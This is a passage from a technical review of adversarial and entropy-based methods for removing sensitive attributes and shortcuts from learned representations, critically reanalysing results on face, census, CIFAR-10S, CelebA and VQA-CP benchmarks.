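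*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fundamental leakage" for what an observer can infer about an attribute from the target label alone. In the cow example, someone who knows the species can guess the background with 90% accuracy. The baseline for a probe is therefore 90% rather than 50%, and a probe that only reaches 90% is no evidence that the representation contains the background itself. Stadler and colleagues also prove that if no input determines the target label with certainty, every useful representation reveals more about some attribute than the label does, though not necessarily about the attribute one wanted to hide.

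One more attainable aim is to keep only the target information that the attribute does not share. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) studies representations that carry no information about s and maximise I(h; t|s), the information they give about the target once s is known. For the photographs, this information distinguishes cows from camels on the same background.

Correlation between an attribute and the target also makes the attribute harder to remove in trained networks. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that after adversarial training, a new logistic-regression probe recovered considerable information about the attribute, even though the original adversary's predictions had become less accurate. The paper gives two likely causes, which are an adversary with too little capacity and attributes correlated with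 the target.

### Removing the floor by reweighting

Reweighting the training photographs removes the floor. Each photograph gets the weight p(s)p(t)/p(s,t), which is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 for the two common groups and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the two rare ones. Each group then counts as much as 250 photographs. In the weighted data, cows appear on grass as often as on sand, so a discriminator given only the species outputs (0.5, 0.5). The encoder can now minimize the loss while keeping information about the species.

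These weights are essential for training the discriminator, because its training data determine what it predicts from a cow. They require background labels. They also give 100 rare photographs half of the total weight, so a large network may memorise those photographs. They cannot help when a group is empty, as in the EB1 face data, which contained no older women or younger men.

Reweighting also makes any improvement harder to interpret. If the target predictor's loss uses the same weights, grass no longer predicts the label in its training data either. Kirichenko and colleagues showed on Waterbirds that balanced data can greatly improve worst-group accuracy without any discriminator. Measuring what the entropy term adds would therefore require comparing training with the term to ordinary training on the same weighted data.

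### A game with three weights

Training may not reach the optimum, so Roy and Boddeti studied its dynamics using a single weight for each player, with w₁ for the encoder, w₂ for the discriminator and w₃ for the predictor. The four samples all have input x = 1 and cover every combination of a binary target and a binary attribute. The discriminator's logit is w₁w₂ and the predictor's is w₁w₃. All the gradients are zero when the three weights are zero.

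Roy and Boddeti started the weights close to this stationary point and let all the players take gradient steps simultaneously. With w₃ fixed at zero, the encoder and discriminator circled the point in the likelihood version and converged in the entropy version.

The gradients for small weights explain the difference. With α set to one, the discriminator changes w₂ at a rate of −w₁²w₂/4. The likelihood encoder maximizes the loss that the discriminator minimizes, so it changes w₁ at a rate of +w₁w₂²/4. The growth of w₁² exactly offsets the shrinkage of w₂², so w₁² + w₂² stays constant, and the weights can move around the stationary point but cannot approach it. The entropy encoder changes w₁ at a rate of −w₁w₂²/4, so both weights shrink and the discriminator's logit goes to zero.

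This is evidence only about stability, because every input is identical and so the representation has no attribute information to lose. The result also depends on the form of the discriminator. Both versions converged when Roy and Boddeti used one that squares the representation and adds a constant. They did find less leakage with entropy training in a slightly larger experiment, on two-dimensional points that had a shape to predict and a colour to hide. A new adversary identified the colour 63% of the time after entropy training and 70% after likelihood training, compared with about 50% for guessing.

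### Lighting, income and credit

The Extended Yale B dataset contains photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. The task is to recognise the person while hiding the light's direction. The 190 training images appear to include one for each combination of person and direction, which would satisfy the independence and balance conditions. Roy and Boddeti trained a new adversary on the finished features and tested it on 1,096 other images.

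| Method | Lighting recovered (chance 20%) | Identity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the original images | 96% | 78% |
| Likelihood game | 57% | 89% |
| Entropy game | 40% | 89% |

Entropy training hid much more of the lighting information without lowering identity accuracy, but the adversary still identified the lighting correctly twice as often as chance. The rise in identity accuracy from 78% to 89% may not come from hiding the lighting, because the first row is from a simpler model, not the same network trained without a discriminator.

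*On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) showed that the lighting information could be removed. Its predictor and adversary are linear regressions with squared-error losses, so the best encoder can be calculated directly instead of searched for by gradient descent. A version with a non-linear encoder reduced lighting accuracy to 20%, with identity accuracy at 86%. Sadeghi and colleagues also trained their game with simultaneous gradient steps and found this highly unstable on most datasets, despite trying different optimisers and settings.

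The task on the Adult census dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 while hiding their gender. Income accuracy was 84.6% with the entropy game and 84.4% with the likelihood game. The adversary identified gender with 65.5% accuracy in the entropy game and 67.7% in the likelihood game, but always guessing the majority gender gives 67.4%, according to Sadeghi and colleagues' comparison. The entropy game's apparent advantage therefore comes from an adversary that did worse than a constant guess.

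Accuracy can also miss information in the features when one class dominates. Suppose the features divide people into two equal groups, one 85% male and the other just over 50% male. The best guess is "male" in both groups, so accuracy stays at the majority rate even though the features carry information about gender. A KL divergence measured against the dataset's proportions would detect this information.

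The German credit dataset has records of 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit. Roy and Boddeti reported that the entropy game gave 86.3% accuracy on credit and 72.7% on the attribute, against 74.4% and 80.2% for the likelihood game. Sadeghi and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original, list the entropy game's results as 72.5% and 80.0%. The papers also differ on whether the attribute was gender or age. In the later version, guessing the majority class gives about 81% on the attribute, so attribute accuracy shows no leakage from either game, and the large gain in credit accuracy disappears.

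### Hiding the class while revealing its category

Roy and Boddeti also built two tasks from standard collections of small images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, six of living things and four of objects. The target is whether the image shows a living thing or an object, and the attribute to hide is the class. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, such as trees or fish. The target is the group, and the attribute to hide is again the class.

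The stated ideal is perfect target accuracy with the adversary at chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. But no representation can achieve both. If the adversary can tell the correct group from the representation, it can pick one of that group's classes at random and be right 20% of the time on average in either dataset. With an imperfect predictor, the success rate of this strategy is proportional to the predictor's accuracy. The last column of the table gives the resulting rate.

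| Dataset and method | Target accuracy | Class recovered by adversary | Class guessed from predicted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no protection | 97.75% | 23.44% | about 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, likelihood | 97.52% | 20.83% | about 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, entropy | 97.53% | 21.17% | about 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, entropy | 92.34% | 12.00% | about 18% |
| CIFAR-100, no protection | 71.99% | 30.69% | 14.4% |
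| CIFAR-100, likelihood | 70.52% | 15.09% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100, entropy | 70.50% | 16.43% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100, entropy | 59.11% | 2.81% | 11.8% |

Roy and Boddeti conclude that entropy gives the better trade-off in both datasets, but the likelihood game leaked slightly less at high target accuracy. The entropy game's advantage is at lower target accuracies, where the adversary's results are implausibly low. At 59.11% target accuracy on CIFAR-100, the adversary recovered the class 2.81% of the time, while guessing a class from the predicted group would have succeeded 11.8% of the time. The representation therefore contained more information about the class than this adversary recovered.

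The entropy measurements have the same problem. On CIFAR-10, Roy and Boddeti report an adversary entropy of 2.26 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30, with 97.14% accuracy on the target, which is whether the image shows a living thing. But knowing the target leaves an average of only 1.63 nats of uncertainty about the class, and allowing for the predictor's errors adds at most 0.13. At the theorem's optimum, the adversary's entropy would therefore be at most about 1.76 nats. The higher reported value suggests that the adversary was underconfident, not that the class had become almost unpredictable.

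### Confusing a class with its neighbours

In their 2025 work on private representations, Klein and Nabi keep the entropy game but change the output the encoder tries to get from the adversary. Their encoder splits the representation into a target part and a residual part. The residual part learns the sensitive attribute and is discarded after training. For the target part, they introduce "focal entropy", which takes the k attribute classes most similar to the true one for each input and pushes the adversary's output to be even within this group and, separately, within the remaining classes. This should make the adversary confuse a face with similar faces, not just with faces in general.

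On the CIFAR-100 task, with k set to 5, target accuracy was 82% with focal entropy and 70% with ordinary entropy, and the adversary recovered the class 16% of the time with both. At 82% target accuracy, guessing a class at random from the predicted group would be right 16.4% of the time, so the adversary found essentially nothing beyond the group.

The floor under correlation may explain much of this gain. If the five similar classes are the members of the image's own group, a discriminator that can identify only the group should spread its output evenly among them. The new loss then no longer penalises the encoder for revealing the target. Klein and Nabi argue instead that ordinary entropy treats all classes alike, which lets training fall into trivial solutions such as swapping class labels. They observed repeated oscillations in accuracy with ordinary entropy and smoother convergence with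 focal entropy. But a confident swap has low entropy, so it could be at most a passing stage in those oscillations, not an optimum of the loss.

Klein and Nabi also tried to hide the identity of celebrities while preserving attributes such as smiling. Attribute accuracy was 90% with both ordinary and focal entropy. The adversary identified the person 6.1% of the time with ordinary entropy and 0.7% with focal entropy, compared with a chance rate below 0.1%. With focal entropy, a probe with about twice the capacity raised the identification rate only to 0.9%.

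On Yale B, Klein and Nabi report 90% identity accuracy and lighting accuracy at the chance level of 20%, down from Roy and Boddeti's 40%. Focal entropy cannot explain this improvement, because they set k to the total number of lighting directions for this dataset. That puts all the classes in the similar group, so focal entropy becomes ordinary entropy. The improvement must come from other changes, such as the divided representation or the warm-up phase before adversarial training. Klein and Nabi's comparison also overstates the improvement, because it lists the earlier method at 57%, which was the likelihood game's result.

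In earlier work, Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, also split the representation and encouraged its two parts to occupy perpendicular directions. They tested this constraint and entropy maximisation separately and together. The combination reduced leakage on four of five datasets. On those four, neither component alone did noticeably better than training the network to predict the target and the attribute from their respective parts. On the fifth, CIFAR-10, the directional constraint alone hid the class best.

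The training algorithm may explain why entropy alone has a weak effect. Sarhan and colleagues train the attribute head to recognise the attribute only from the residual part, then apply the same head to the target part and maximise its entropy there. The entropy gradient reaches both the head and the encoder. Because the head is never trained to find the attribute in the target part, it can become uncertain there while the attribute can still be predicted from that part.

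## Colour and greyscale images: a comparison in which accuracy fell

The uniform-target loss brought large gains in some of the face experiments but lowered accuracy in a test where the researchers controlled the shortcut completely. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) compared it with several other remedies on an altered image collection called CIFAR-10S (the S stands for "skewed").

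### An artificial shortcut

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes. Wang and colleagues converted 5% of the pictures to greyscale in five of the classes and 95% in the other five. Half of the training pictures are therefore in colour, but whether a picture is in colour predicts with 95% accuracy which group of five classes it belongs to. The test set comes in two copies, one all in colour and one all in greyscale, so colour does not help predict the class in either copy.

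An ordinary network trained on the skewed pictures scored 89.0% on the colour test images, while the same network trained only on greyscale pictures scored 93.0%. Greyscale pictures contain less information than the colour originals, so a lack of information can't explain the first network's lower score. That network had learned to treat colour as a clue to the class, and on colour images it mostly predicted the five classes whose training pictures were mostly in colour. The four-point difference therefore directly measures the accuracy lost to the shortcut. A network trained only on colour pictures scored 95.1%, so one that used colour well without relying on the shortcut could do better still.

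### Accuracy and bias on the balanced test

The table gives accuracy averaged over the colour and greyscale test images, with each figure a mean of five training runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling the rare pictures | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Uniform target | 83.8% | 0.101 |
| Gradient reversal with projection | 84.1% | 0.094 |
| One classifier for all 20 pairs of class and colour | 90.3% | 0.040 |
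| Separate classifiers for colour and greyscale | 92.0% | 0.004 |

The projection in the fourth row removes the part of the main task's gradient that would help the branch predict the attribute. Accuracy fell by more than four points with both adversarial methods, far more than it varied between runs.

For each class, Wang and colleagues took the test images assigned to it and found the share that came from the more common of the two copies, colour or greyscale. The bias score is the average of these shares minus 0.5, so a score of 0.074 means that the split was typically 57 to 43. Because the two copies show the same objects, an uneven split can only come from colour. The score therefore measures reliance on colour, and the uniform target raised it.

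If colour affects all ten classes equally, the score is also the net share of test images that the network puts in the wrong group of five because of colour. On that assumption, colour accounts for about 7 points of the ordinary network's 11.5% error rate and about 10 points of the 16.2% error rate under the uniform target. The remaining errors rose from roughly 4 points to 6. The uniform target therefore seems to have made the network both more dependent on colour and worse at telling objects apart.

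The uniform target also lowered accuracy when Wang and colleagues replaced the grey pictures with small ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Accuracy was 79.4% with ordinary training, 74.1% with the uniform target and 83.5% with separate classifiers.

### Using the attribute instead of hiding it

The uniform target is meant to leave the network with no information about the attribute. The two most accurate methods in the table instead use the colour labels explicitly during training and then correct for the skew when making predictions.

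The 20-way classifier predicts the class and the colour type together. Its probability for each pair is divided by that pair's frequency in training, which cancels the advantage of the common pairs. The probabilities for the colour and greyscale versions of each class are then added. Without the division, accuracy was 87.3%, below that of the ordinary network.

The best method has one encoder and two ten-way heads. Colour pictures train one head and greyscale pictures train the other, so neither head can use colour to distinguish between classes. At test time, the network adds the two heads' scores for each class and picks the highest total, so the picture doesn't have to be labelled as colour or greyscale. Adding the scores is essential, since using only the head that matched the picture gave 88.9%. The colour head was trained on only 250 examples of each mostly grey class, while the greyscale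 head was trained on 4,750.

### Redundant encoding

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of blindness to redundant encoding, in which other features together reveal an attribute even when nothing records it directly. They give the example of a bank that wants to assess loan applications without regard to gender. If an applicant's employment history lists "nurse", the bank can infer that the applicant is probably a woman. To hide her gender, the bank would have to discard her employment history, which it needs to judge the loan.

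They offer three pieces of evidence that something similar happened in their networks. First, a linear probe distinguished colour from greyscale with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards. They take this drop as a sign that the training worked, but 78.2% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing on balanced images. The paper does not specify whether the probe's images were balanced. If the images were skewed like the training set, knowing the object would be enough to guess the colour type 95% of the time, so 78.2% would mean that the features had lost information about the object. In either case, the training did not remove the colour information while leaving everything else intact.

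Second, a two-dimensional plot of the features shows classes overlapping after adversarial training, but it comes from the gradient-reversal network, not the uniform-target one. Third, a linear probe separated colour from greyscale images with 82% accuracy using the features of a network trained only on colour images. That network had no skew to exploit, so Wang and colleagues argue that the distinction arises naturally in good features and that suppressing it should harm them. But the probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network's accuracy depends on it, as with the tense information that Ravichander and colleagues found in their language models.

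The greyscale-trained network shows that blindness to colour need not reduce accuracy here. A system that turned every picture grey before classifying it would have no information about the original colours, and the 93.0% result suggests that it would beat all the methods in the table. The uniform-target loss would still penalise its encoder, because the object alone predicts the colour type in the skewed training data.

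A bound cited in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe this conflict is. In the cow example, predictions independent of the background could be at most 60% accurate. With the stronger skew here, predictions independent of colour could be right on at most 55% of the training set. The uniform-target network was clearly far from that point, so its two losses were probably still in conflict when training ended.

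Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a related limit in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. If the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removing an attribute can't take out information that an ordinary network would use and still leave the features equally useful for the task. Their theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from removal when the correlation disappears at test time, as it does in CIFAR-10S, but removal failed there too.

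### Optimiser, layer and loss weight

The comparison on CIFAR-10S was not perfectly controlled. Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary network for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the adversarial networks for 500 epochs with a different optimiser, Adam, at a much lower learning rate. They report no ordinary network trained with Adam, so the optimiser may account for part of the 4.7-point drop in accuracy. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that the choice of optimiser can affect both accuracy and the gap between groups. SGD did better than Adam on celebrity faces but worse on a collection of skin images.

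The choice of layer is a less likely explanation. The uniform-target branch was attached to the penultimate layer and the gradient-reversal branch to the final one, but other combinations of layer and loss gave similar results.

The loss weight is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in accuracy. At a weight of zero the method is ordinary training, so a small enough weight should barely reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues tuned their settings on 10,000 held-out training images but did not report how accuracy varied with the weight. If those images were skewed like the rest, the tuning would have favoured networks that used colour.

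### Gender in celebrity photographs

Wang and colleagues' experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, avoids the difference in optimisers. They trained networks with Adam to recognise 39 attributes, such as smiling, and treated gender as the attribute to hide. On average, 80% of the pictures with a given attribute showed the gender in which it was more common. They scored 34 of the attributes by mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks pictures that have an attribute above those that don't. They weighted the pictures so that men and women with each attribute counted equally.

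The score was 74.7 with ordinary training, 71.9 with the uniform target and 76.3 with separate classifiers. The uniform target also raised bias amplification, the amount by which predictions exaggerate an attribute's existing gender imbalance, from 0.010 to 0.019. With separate classifiers it was −0.035, so the predictions were more balanced than the data.

The optimiser cannot explain this loss of accuracy, but the selection rule may have contributed to it. Wang and colleagues searched over loss weights and kept the best adversarial network among those that lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by at least one point. They excluded weaker settings because these amounted to ordinary training. But the rule required very little removal, and the selected network still lost 2.8 points of accuracy.

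Oversampling scored highest on CelebA, at 77.6. It had barely helped on CIFAR-10S, where it repeated the same few rare pictures. Separate classifiers helped most with strongly skewed attributes and improved every attribute with a skew above 80%.

### Training on 5% of the images

In *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021) repeated the comparison with 5% of the training images. This left 250 images per class in CIFAR-10S, only about 12 of which were of the rarer type (colour or greyscale).

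| Method | CIFAR-10S accuracy | CIFAR-10S bias score | CelebA precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.58% | 0.349 | 65.34 |
| Uniform target | 42.61% | 0.362 | 56.82 |
| Separate classifiers | 58.82% | 0.027 | 65.73 |

On CIFAR-10S, the uniform target no longer lowered accuracy, but its one-point gain was within the reported margin of error and the bias score rose slightly. In four other versions, which replaced the grey pictures with cropped, blurred or ImageNet ones, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.6. Mazumder and colleagues appear to have trained all the methods with SGD, which would fit the idea that Adam caused some of the original loss. But the ordinary network also did so badly that it had less accuracy to lose. On CelebA, the uniform target did much worse than before, losing 8.5 points and nearly doubling bias amplification, from 0.036 to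 0.070.

The uniform-target loss looked better when added to Mazumder and colleagues' own method. They trained the network to represent two altered versions of a picture alike, then trained a second network to match the first one's predictions. This method alone raised CIFAR-10S accuracy to 50.47% and lowered the bias score to 0.076. Adding the uniform-target loss raised accuracy to 52.71% and lowered the bias score to 0.065.

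### Whether the ranking held in later benchmarks

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested other ways of removing an attribute, and they do not consistently reproduce Wang and colleagues' ranking. Tan and colleagues included an adversarial method called LAFTR in tests on seven image datasets, tuning the optimiser for each method and dataset. LAFTR scored higher than ordinary training on four datasets and lower on three, with differences from −1.6 to +3.2 points. It did no worse partly because, where possible, they chose versions that lowered neither group's accuracy on validation data. They would therefore have rejected a version that removed more of the attribute but greatly reduced accuracy.

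In one of these tests, separate classifiers scored 74.6% on Waterbirds, against 85.6% for ordinary training. But Tan and colleagues' version needs to know the attribute at test time, so it is closer to the variant that gained only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10S than to the one that adds both heads' scores. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compared separate classifiers with eleven other methods, none of which used a uniform target. By worst-group accuracy, separate classifiers came first on a dataset of cars with two shortcuts, tied for third on CelebA and came eighth on Waterbirds. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods, including separate classifiers, and found that some ways of dividing the data into groups gave worse results than no remedy.

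The evidence on adversarial removal is also mixed. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports little or no improvement from adversarial training when networks outline parts of faces. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) used handwritten digits and two kinds of medical image to test gradient reversal and several methods that split the representation. These methods improved classification when the shortcut was strong in training. The best models combined one of them with oversampling of the rare groups, which weakens the correlation that makes the two losses conflict.

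Parikh and colleagues instead tested removing an attribute from the features only among people with the same true label, and compared this with removing it altogether. On Dutch census data, complete removal lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates between groups from 0.05 to 0.31. Removal within each label kept the AUC at 0.89 and narrowed the gap to 0.03. In CIFAR-10S, removal within each label would mean making the network's features alike for colour and greyscale pictures of the same kind of object, which a network that ignored colour would already do.

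## Visual question answering with a question-only branch

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, and usually picks its answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) cites figures showing that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of "What sport is...?" questions in VQA v1, an early dataset. A model can therefore learn to answer "tennis" to any question about sport without using the photograph. The shortcut comes from the question, which the model cannot ignore because it specifies what to look for.

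### A test with different answer frequencies

The usual test for this shortcut is VQA-CP ("changing priors"). Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) created it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by redividing existing data. They grouped questions with the same first few words and the same correct answer, then put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport...?" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Both sets contain the same kind of photographs.

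The Stacked Attention Network (SAN) scored 52.0% on VQA v2 and 25.0% on its redivided version, VQA-CP v2. A model that received only the question fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. The language shortcut is weaker in VQA v2 than in VQA v1 because VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers.

### The question-only head and the entropy term

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a small two-layer head to the question encoder. The encoder turns the question into a vector q, and the head predicts the answer from q alone. The full model predicts it from q and the image features v. The head trains to answer as well as it can, while the question encoder minimises

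L_full − λ_Q · L_head − λ_H · [H(head) − H(full)]

L_full and L_head are the cross-entropies of the two predictions, H is entropy, and the two λs are weights. The second term is gradient reversal. The third, called the difference of entropies, encourages the encoder to make the head less certain and the full model more certain. Making the head less certain is entropy maximisation, which is related to the uniform-target loss. Making the full model more certain reflects the idea that the image should help it settle on an answer. It is reasonable to expect a blue sky from the question alone, but the model should change its answer if the photograph shows another colour.

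Only the question encoder receives the gradient of the entropy term. In the formal game the head opposes the encoder, so it could lower its entropy by answering every question confidently. If it were trained to cooperate instead, it could give the same output for every question. The full model's other layers could also satisfy their half of the term by making confident predictions on every input, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues observed that this led to severe overfitting.

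A strong penalty removes useful information along with the shortcut. Suppose the encoder keeps only the fact that a question asks for a colour, with no hint about which of ten colours is likely. The head's best output then has an entropy of log 10, or 2.3 nats, whereas a uniform output over SAN's 1,000 possible answers has an entropy of 6.9 nats. The entropy can rise by the remaining 4.6 nats only if the encoder makes questions about colour indistinguishable from questions about sport or number, which deprives the full model of the information it needs to give the right kind of answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe this failure for large values of λ_Q. Without the entropy term, SAN's accuracy began to fall when λ_Q passed about 0.2, but a much wider range of values worked once the term was included.

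### Results for each term

The table shows accuracy in percent for SAN and for a stronger model, UpDn, which represents the picture as a set of detected objects. "Other" questions have answers other than yes, no or a number.

| Model and added terms | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 24.96 | 38.35 | 21.74 | 52.41 |
| SAN, reversal | 27.24 | 54.50 | 16.33 | 52.18 |
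| SAN, entropy term | 25.75 | 42.21 | 20.87 | 52.38 |
| SAN, both | 33.29 | 56.65 | 26.02 | 52.31 |
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn, reversal | 40.08 | 42.34 | 46.33 | 60.53 |
| UpDn, entropy term | 40.43 | 42.62 | 47.03 | 63.43 |
| UpDn, both | 41.17 | 65.49 | 35.48 | 62.75 |

The entropy term alone added less than a point to either model. Together the two terms added 8.3 points to SAN but only 1.4 to UpDn. UpDn gained little overall because better answers to yes/no questions added about 6.8 points to the total, while worse answers to "other" questions removed 5.9.

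On the more biased VQA-CP v1, both terms together raised SAN's accuracy from 26.9% to 43.4%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also report gains of about one point for each term alone, but their accuracies by question type do not support these gains. Those accuracies, combined using weights inferred from other models' results, imply an overall score of about 25.1% with reversal alone and 27.0% with the entropy term alone. On ordinary VQA v1, both terms together lowered SAN's accuracy by 3.7 points.

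The question encoding lost some information. After training with both terms on VQA-CP v2, the head answered 13.9% of the training questions correctly, compared with 24.8% for a head trained on an ordinary SAN's encodings. The 13.9% is for the head that the encoder trained against, not a fresh probe. It is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing uniformly among 1,000 answers, so the method improved SAN but came nowhere near removing all the information about the answer from the question encoding.

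### Gains on yes/no questions, losses elsewhere

Grand and Belinkov tested gradient reversal without the entropy term on another implementation of UpDn. Accuracy on VQA-CP v1 rose from 37.9% to 45.7%. On VQA-CP v2 it fell from 38.8% to 36.3%, and no combination of weights beat ordinary training until they introduced the reversal gradually. Accuracy reached 42.3% when they used no reversal for the first 2,000 steps and then increased it linearly over the next 4,000. They found that the question-only head added a lot of noise to the encoder's gradients, and training often diverged when the head's weight was large.

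Grand and Belinkov also held out a tenth of the training data to test the same models on unchanged answer frequencies. Accuracy on this held-out data fell from 65.8% to 46.9% on v1 and from 67.8% to 56.9% on v2, even with the gradual schedule. These drops are much larger than those in the table above, and they could not fully explain the difference.

On the v1 test, yes/no accuracy rose from 42.6% to 77.6%, while accuracy on "other" questions fell from 42.7% to 27.0%. Some of the new mistakes suggest that the model was not using the question properly, as one would expect if its encoder had discarded the question type. It answered "beach" when asked which animal was in a picture. In another case, it gave the colour of a conspicuous orange parrot when the question was about a different part of the picture.

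Grand and Belinkov regard the yes/no result of 77.6%, well above chance, as a sign that the model had partly learned to answer without language priors. But chance is too low a standard on this test, because a model can do well simply by preferring whichever answer was rare in training. About 90% of "Is there a...?" questions in the v1 training set have the answer "no", and the test reverses this tendency.

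### How to do well on VQA-CP without looking

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed how far this trick can go. One of its methods ignores the picture and picks an answer at random, giving higher probability to answers that were rarer in training for that type of question. Another trains UpDn normally and then forbids its top-ranked answer. A third, the random-image penalty, resembles a question-only adversary. It pairs each question with a picture from another question and trains the model to give the original answer a low probability.

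The table's first column shows accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training data. The last column shows accuracy after retraining the method on VQA v2.

| Method | Held-out training data | VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no in test | Other in test | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| Inverted random guessing | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
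| Top answer forbidden | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
| Random-image penalty, strong | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

Inverted guessing scored higher on yes/no questions than every published method in the comparison, and forbidding the top answer beat ordinary UpDn overall. Teney and colleagues identify three faults in how researchers had used the test. The researchers' methods relied, deliberately or not, on the near-inversion of the answer frequencies. They chose settings on the test set, since VQA-CP has no validation set. And they checked for harm on familiar data by training a second model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and a method that inverts frequencies has less to invert. The random-image penalty lowers the score by 2.7 points in this check, but by 10.5 on the held-out questions.

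Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on "other" questions alone, because these have too many possible answers for inversion to work. When they trained on only these questions, the best random-image penalty raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% and lowered accuracy on the held-out questions from 59.1% to 56.9%. The 2-point gain is some evidence of better generalisation, but it is much smaller than the 16.6-point gain in the table. On "other" questions in VQA-CP v2, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' two terms together raised SAN's accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered UpDn's by 10.6. They too chose their weights on the test set.

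### Gains from irrelevant and random image regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied remedies that try to improve visual grounding, the model's use of the relevant part of the picture to answer, without a question-only branch. HINT trains a model so that its sensitivity to each image region matches the importance people gave that region. SCR penalises the model when a correct answer depends more on unimportant regions than on important ones. Shrestha and colleagues applied both methods to a trained UpDn, first with the human annotations, then with inverted importance scores, so that irrelevant regions counted most, and finally with random scores.

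| Further training | VQA-CP v2 test | VQA-CP v2 training set | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, new random cues each epoch | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 49.1 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 49.2 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| SCR, new random cues each epoch | 49.2 | 69.6 | 61.5 |
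| Penalty on all answers, 1% of data | 48.9 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
| Penalty on all answers, all data | 48.2 | 75.7 | 62.4 |

The quality of the cues made almost no difference to test accuracy. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the versions of either method, and the versions using human cues were right or wrong on the same questions as the other versions about 90% of the time. Human cues brought HINT's sensitivities closer to the regions people had marked, but this did not produce the gain in accuracy. Even then, the region that most influenced a correct answer was outside the three most relevant regions in 70% of cases for HINT and 80% for SCR.

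Every version lowered accuracy on the training set. Shrestha and colleagues therefore proposed that the gains came from a regularisation effect, in which worse training performance makes the model lose some of its language priors. To test this, they devised a penalty that needs no annotations. UpDn gives each possible answer a separate score between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the binary cross-entropy between these scores and zero. Added to the usual loss, the penalty pushes down the scores of all answers, right or wrong. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about as much as the grounding methods did. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 69.8%, but accuracy on "other" questions rose only from 47.2% to 47.8%.

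This penalty pushes every score towards zero and acts on the full model instead of a branch, so it is not a uniform target. Its gradient on an answer's logit is the answer's current score, s, so it pushes hardest against the answers the model scores highest. The ordinary loss has gradient s − a, where a is the correct score. If the two losses have equal weight, their gradients sum to zero at s = a/2. A perfectly flexible model would thus halve every score and rank the answers as before. The improvement in accuracy probably comes from how the model changes during a short period of further training, not from the loss's optimum.

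Shrestha and colleagues did not test a question-only head, so their results do not prove that such heads work by regularisation alone. But they show that a model can gain eight or nine points on VQA-CP without using the picture any better. Question-only heads give UpDn no larger a gain, and their gains also come mostly from yes/no questions. The fall in the head's accuracy is better evidence that the heads changed the encoding, but it does not show that this change caused the gain. A comparable control would train the head on shuffled answers and send its reversed gradient into the encoder. If accuracy still rose, the removal of language information could not explain the gain.

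Later measurements confirm that accuracy on VQA-CP is a poor indicator of whether a model uses the image. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, tested an ordinary UpDn model on VQA-CP v2 questions that have annotated image regions. The model answered 14% of the questions correctly with good grounding and 36% correctly without it.

### Branches that should be confident

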